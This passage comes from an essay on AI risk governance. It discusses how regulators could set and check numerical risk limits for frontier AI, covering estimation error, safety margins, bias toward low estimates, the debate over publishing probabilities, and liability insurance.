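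Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits because the public bears much of the risk. Whoever sets them has to weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers, decide how much spending on safety is justified, and choose how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. An AI company can provide information on all three, but it also profits from releasing its systems.

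### From a limit to a test

An invented example shows how an analyst could turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Suppose 20 small groups a year try to carry out a biological attack that would kill thousands. Each has to get the materials, produce the weapon and release it effectively. An AI model helps only with production.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try each year | 20 | 20 |
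| Chance of getting the materials | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of producing the weapon | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of releasing it effectively | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that a group succeeds | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Chance of an attack in a year | 0.4% | 2% |

The model adds 1.6 percentage points to the yearly risk. If the limit on the increase is 1 point, the company needs safeguards that keep at least 38% of the groups from getting the model's help. If the limit is 0.01 points, that share rises to 99.4%.

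The limit also determines how capable a model can be before it needs any safeguards. Each percentage point added to the chance of producing the weapon adds 0.2 points to the yearly risk. A model therefore crosses the capability threshold when it raises that chance from 2% to 7% if the limit is 1 point, or from 2% to 2.05% if the limit is 0.01 points.

Researchers could test whether a model has crossed the threshold by asking volunteers to make a harmless substitute for the weapon, half with the model's help and half without. About 270 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 7% in the share who succeed. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.05% would take about 1.2 million in each group. A company with the stricter limit would therefore have to add safeguards whenever it could not rule out that its model helped at all, as OpenAI does when it cannot rule out that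 a model has reached a threshold.

The calculation also treats every group as equally skilled. Suppose instead that half the groups have no chance of producing or releasing a weapon, and the other half have a 4% chance of producing one and a 10% chance of releasing it. The averages are still 2% and 5%, but the yearly risk without AI doubles to 0.8%, because the groups that are better at producing a weapon are also better at releasing it. Analysts can represent such connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

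SaferAI, a French non-profit, has built models of this kind for nine types of cyberattack. It breaks each attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts, and language models simulating experts, estimate how these quantities change as AI systems score higher on hacking tests. A computer simulation then combines the ranges of uncertainty in these estimates. This connects a test score to an amount of harm, a step missing from most company frameworks. But the connection is still expert judgement, because there are few recorded attacks where anyone knows how much AI contributed.

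In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also introduced safeguards, including compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The AI would therefore add 1.2 percentage points without the safeguards and 0.1 with them. The safeguards would bring the increase below a limit of 1 point, but it would still be ten times a limit of 0.01 points.

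## How should a limit be set if estimates may be wrong by a factor of a hundred?

Suppose a regulator allows an AI system only if its chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 a year. A company wants to release a system whose true risk is 1% a year, a hundred times the limit. Nobody knows the true risk, so the regulator compares an analyst's estimate with the limit. If the estimate is more than a hundred times too low, the regulator will allow the system.

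How often a system with a true risk of 1% passes a limit of one in 10,000 depends on the size of the analyst's errors. This example assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The system passes only if the estimate is too low by at least a factor of 100. If the standard deviation is a factor of 10, about two thirds of estimates are within a factor of 10 of the truth. The estimate must then be at least two standard deviations too low for the system to pass, which has a 2% chance. If the standard deviation is a factor of 100, one standard deviation is enough, and the chance is 16%.

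| Standard deviation of the error | One estimate passes the system | Lowest of five passes it | Median of five passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 0.001% | 0.007% | Almost never |
| Factor of 10 | 2% | 11% | 0.01% |
| Factor of 100 | 16% | 58% | 3% |

The last two columns assume that five analysts make independent errors. A company that pays for five estimates and submits the lowest has a better than even chance of getting approval in the worst case. Even without dishonesty, if five companies are considering the same dangerous training method and each gets one estimate, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will go ahead.

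Expert disagreement gives a rough idea of which row applies. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. On a logarithmic scale, a bell curve with that middle half has a standard deviation of a factor of about 18. But this measures only disagreement, so it would miss any error the experts share. The mortgage ratings were mostly wrong by a factor of around a hundred or more, so the bottom row is plausible.

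A regulator also needs to know how dangerous the approved systems are. For example, a regulator might assess 50 systems with a risk of 1% and 50 with a risk of one in a million against a limit of one in ten thousand. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of 100, about 8 of the dangerous systems and 42 of the safe ones will pass. The average risk of the approved systems will be about 0.16%, or 16 times the limit, although each was estimated to be below it.

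### The safety margin

The obvious remedy is to require an estimate well below the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, and the regulator wants a system with exactly that risk to pass only 5% of the time. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre. If the standard deviation is a factor of 10, the estimate must be below the limit by a factor of 10^1.645, or about 44, so the company would have to present an estimate of about 1 in 440,000. If the standard deviation is a factor of 100, the margin is 10^3.29, or about 1,950, and the estimate would have to be about 1 in 20 million.

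Such a margin rejects many safe systems. If the estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of 100, a system with a true risk of one in a million would pass only 26% of the time, although it is a hundred times safer than the limit requires. A system would need a true risk of about 1 in 38 billion to pass 95% of the time.

The 5% is a choice, and a less ambitious regulator could use a smaller margin. A margin of only about 20 would keep the chance of approval at 5% for systems with a 1% risk, instead of for systems at the limit. Better estimates would reduce the margin more. If the standard deviation were a factor of 3, a margin of 6 would be enough even for systems exactly at the limit.

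The EU's Code of Practice already calls for a margin but doesn't specify its size. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the margin is meant to cover improvements in a model after testing, capabilities that tests fail to reveal, and safeguards that people get around. The paper reports that companies often leave the margin out.

### Could anyone support a figure of 1 in 20 million?

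Other industries have limits almost this low. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a collection of safety standards, lists a limit of about 1 in 10 million a year for a large release of radioactivity from a French or Russian reactor, and for the failure of a European concert hall or grandstand. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks AI companies for proof that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million. He calls this "in line with nuclear reactor requirements", but it is ten times stricter than the strictest reactor limit in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*.

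A limit can be in force even if nobody can show that a system meets it. By the rule of three, it takes about 60 million trials without an event to put the upper bound on a risk at 1 in 20 million. A developer could run a model 60 million times and count its bad answers, but nobody can observe an AI industry for 60 million years to test a limit on annual risk.

A calculated risk can also be wrong because the analysis behind it is flawed. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% when the analysis is flawed, the chance of a flaw must be below one in a million to justify a total risk of 1 in 20 million. Hardly any safety report is that reliable. AI also has no theory as dependable as the laws of motion, which let astronomers justify very small probabilities of an asteroid impact.

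People can easily produce such a number by judgement, as the public did with a median estimate of 1 in 15 million for human extinction, but that ease is a reason to distrust the number.

A limit with a huge margin could therefore favour bad analysts, because someone who ignored possible mistakes in the analysis could report a risk of 1 in 20 million, while someone who honestly allowed for them almost never could. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* warns against rules that require "fake low probabilities" backed by clever experiments, and a margin of 1,950 would encourage such estimates.

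### Reasons to estimate low

The calculations so far assume that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. But a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to prefer low estimates. If its analysts' figures are ten times too low on average, a 1% risk passes 16% of the time when the standard deviation is a factor of 10, up from 2% without this bias, and 31% of the time when it is a factor of 100.

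A tenfold bias is hard to spot in a detailed model. An analyst who multiplies six uncertain quantities can cut the result by a factor of ten by lowering each by about a third. Each choice could look reasonable, and the analyst may not notice the pattern.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts on AI policy in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how limits are set scored 1.54, the second-highest result. The experts also agreed that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44) and that reliable ways to estimate risk are lacking (1.23).

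The experts were split on whether exceeding a risk limit should automatically bar a system from release (average score 0.00). They hesitated mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. They were much more willing to let a limit inform the decision (1.22) or trigger further scrutiny (1.49). The questionnaire's premise was that some kind of limit is useful, so the results probably understate opposition to limits.

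Estimates can also be biased upward. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and because a high estimate has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. They add that the log score's heavy penalty for missing a rare event may lead an uncertain forecaster to give a high number to be safe. These pressures don't cancel out a company's bias, because the estimates used in public debate may well be too high while those in the companies' own safety reports are too low.

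### Should anyone state a number at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use probabilities of human extinction from AI to make policy. Their argument is partly about legitimacy. A government that stops people from releasing open AI models, for instance, owes them a reason they could accept. A forecaster's number gives them such a reason only if the forecaster can explain where it came from, and the explanations in the persuasion tournament were mostly speculation anybody could offer.

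They also argue that a good track record can't make up for a missing explanation. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the first would have the better log score. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

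Those totals are so large partly because only one question in a hundred is about an event with a probability below 1%. A test made up entirely of rare events needs far fewer outcomes, as with the 300 dams, so the thought experiment exaggerates the difficulty in general. It isn't wrong about a possible AI catastrophe, though, because nobody has 300 comparable cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes if policymakers believe a risk is 1% instead of 0.01%. They answer that it makes little difference if the number is only a signal that experts are worried. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. But the difference is enormous for anyone who multiplies the risk by the harm. The expected death toll from human extinction is over 80 million at 1% and over 800,000 at 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor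 fear that governments would take drastic steps, such as stopping AI development, based on a guess.

The usual reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem, because any decision still assumes something about the risk. Suppose releasing a system would bring benefits worth $10 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A regulator who cares only about expected value would allow the release if they thought the yearly risk was below 0.1%, and forbid it if they thought the risk was higher. Their decision shows only whether their estimate is above or below 0.1%, and real governments are rarely so consistent. But choosing either option still means taking a side in the dispute between 1% and 0.01%, and an assumption is easier to criticise if it is written down.

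Narayanan and Kapoor remark that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic, which implies an optimistic estimate of roughly 0.015%.

Some philosophers reject the reply altogether. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* proposes that people suggest courses of action, criticise them and choose whichever survives best, without assigning probabilities. This is a good way to find flaws in a safety plan, but it is less helpful when every plan that survives criticism still leaves some danger, because people then have to decide how much danger is too much.

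Others need only a very rough number. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that "even a 1% chance" of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 2% can both accept that without settling their disagreement. Someone who puts it at 0.01% can't, and the argument can't show that this person is wrong.

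The strongest demand for numbers comes from people who expect them to be alarming. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer review five company frameworks from 2023 to early 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, published the review, but the three speak only for themselves. They complain that the companies list the dangers they can foresee, write as if no others mattered, and imply, by not estimating the total risk, that whatever remains is small enough to accept.

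Collman and colleagues want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, how reliable it thinks its safeguards are, how often its tests miss a dangerous ability, how much remaining risk it will accept, and how it arrived at each figure, even if a number is a guess. They also predict that honest figures would look reckless and scare off investors, and they think this is why companies do not publish them. Companies have since rewritten several of their safety frameworks, but at least one, Anthropic's, still does not require a probability.

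Their example of good practice is NASA, which publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure. The Shuttle's history supports this practice, even though the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was far too low. Because they gave a number, Feynman could show that it was wrong, which he could not have done with a promise to keep the risk "reliably low".

A risk estimate can mislead readers who don't know what it stands for. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that within an AI lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would board a plane with that risk of crashing. Both readings can be reasonable. Suppose someone's best guess for a risk is 1 in 10,000, but they think it could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. Because the risk could be very large, its average over all the possibilities is about 4%,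 and expected loss depends on that average. A reader is right to be alarmed by the 4%, even though the person who gave it thinks the true risk is probably much lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a number should not decide a policy by itself, but that doesn't justify keeping it secret. If a company has to publish its estimate, its range and its reasoning, critics can challenge them, and a regulator can still base its decision on something else.

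Part of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want restrictions, and for that reason they set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. Russell places it on the companies. When estimates range over a factor of a hundred, whichever side has to prove its case will usually fail. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that the uncertainty applies to their own argument too, since they claim that restricting AI would probably make extinction more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked for policies that also do good if the risk is high.

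### Rules that need less skill with probabilities

British nuclear regulation is based on the principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which often satisfies both requests. A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For example, suppose each of two measures would halve the yearly risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

| Cost of the measure per year | Yearly saving if the risk is 1% | Yearly saving if the risk is 0.01% |
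|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 billion | $500 million |
| $5 billion | $50 billion | $500 million |

People whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred can agree on the cheap measure, because it is worth adopting at either risk, but they will disagree about the expensive one. The principle therefore works well while cheap measures remain, though someone still has to know roughly how much each measure helps. It also needs an upper limit on risk, because a company could do everything practicable and still be left with a risk of 3%. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported the principle for risks between clearly unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels, with a score of 0.90.

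People need almost no skill with probabilities to apply a capability limit, because whoever set the limit has already judged the risk. But Collman and colleagues point out that a test shows the least a model can do, and a user may later get more out of it. Treating a model as past the limit whenever testers can't rule that out adds a safety margin on ability, and companies can defend that margin more easily than a figure of 1 in 20 million.

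In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common minimum limits for all companies, a shared method of measurement, and outside audits. For AI that automates AI research, they test whether a model makes AI progress clearly faster than the earlier trend, instead of estimating the probability of harm. For cybercrime, they multiply the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage it does, but say that their inputs are only illustrative. For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to defend any number. Common limits would stop companies from competing to have the weakest rules, but a shared method would also give every company the same error. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one of five companies goes ahead would fall from 58% to 16%, but in that 16% of cases all five would go ahead.

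Limits on added risk rely on comparison, which people do fairly well. An error that affects the estimates for an old model and a new one equally doesn't change which looks more dangerous. But small increases add up. If each model is allowed to be 50% riskier than the last, twelve releases can raise a 0.01% risk to 1.3%. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem, and note that companies use different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's 2025 framework, which places a model in the critical category only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat. A dangerous model could then fall outside that category because a competitor had already released one like it. Comparing every new model with one fixed baseline would prevent this gradual rise in risk.

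The starting point can be uncertain by a factor of ten, even for a harm that happens every day. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

A regulator could also ask analysts for an upper bound instead of a best guess, and compare the bound with the limit. If the true risk has only a 5% chance of exceeding the bound, this is the same safety margin as before, except that the analyst decides its size. For a best guess of 1 in 10,000, the bound would be 0.44% if the error has a standard deviation of a factor of 10, and 19% if it is a factor of 100. Analysts therefore have to know how wrong they might be, and people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. If an analyst assumes a factor of 10 when the truth is a factor of 100, a system whose true risk is exactly at the limit will pass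 21% of the time instead of 5%.

Using several estimators helps only if their errors differ. If the standard deviation is a factor of 100, relying on the median of five independent estimates means the 1% risk is accepted 3% of the time. If all five rely on the same flawed model, it is accepted 16% of the time, the same as with a single estimate. Who chooses the estimators may matter more than how many there are, because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick ones who tend to give low estimates. The surveyed experts strongly supported checks by accredited outsiders (1.28).

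Insurance would make estimators pay for their mistakes. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil argues for compulsory liability insurance because insurers would be risking their own capital. However, insurers need more skill with small probabilities than anyone else here, since they have to turn the probability into a price. A company that takes the cheapest of five offers is again relying on the lowest of five estimates, though experienced insurers charge more to allow for this. An insurer also can't lose more than it owns. If an insurer with $50 billion covered a 1% annual risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, it would expect to pay out $500 million a year, while the expected damage would be $100 billion a year. The premium would therefore cover only about half a percent of the expected harm, and nobody could collect after an extinction.

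Insurance is more promising for smaller disasters, and insurers can contribute without knowing how likely a disaster is. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers can estimate the cost of a described attack on a power grid from the damage it would do, and they have plenty of past claims to check their estimates against.
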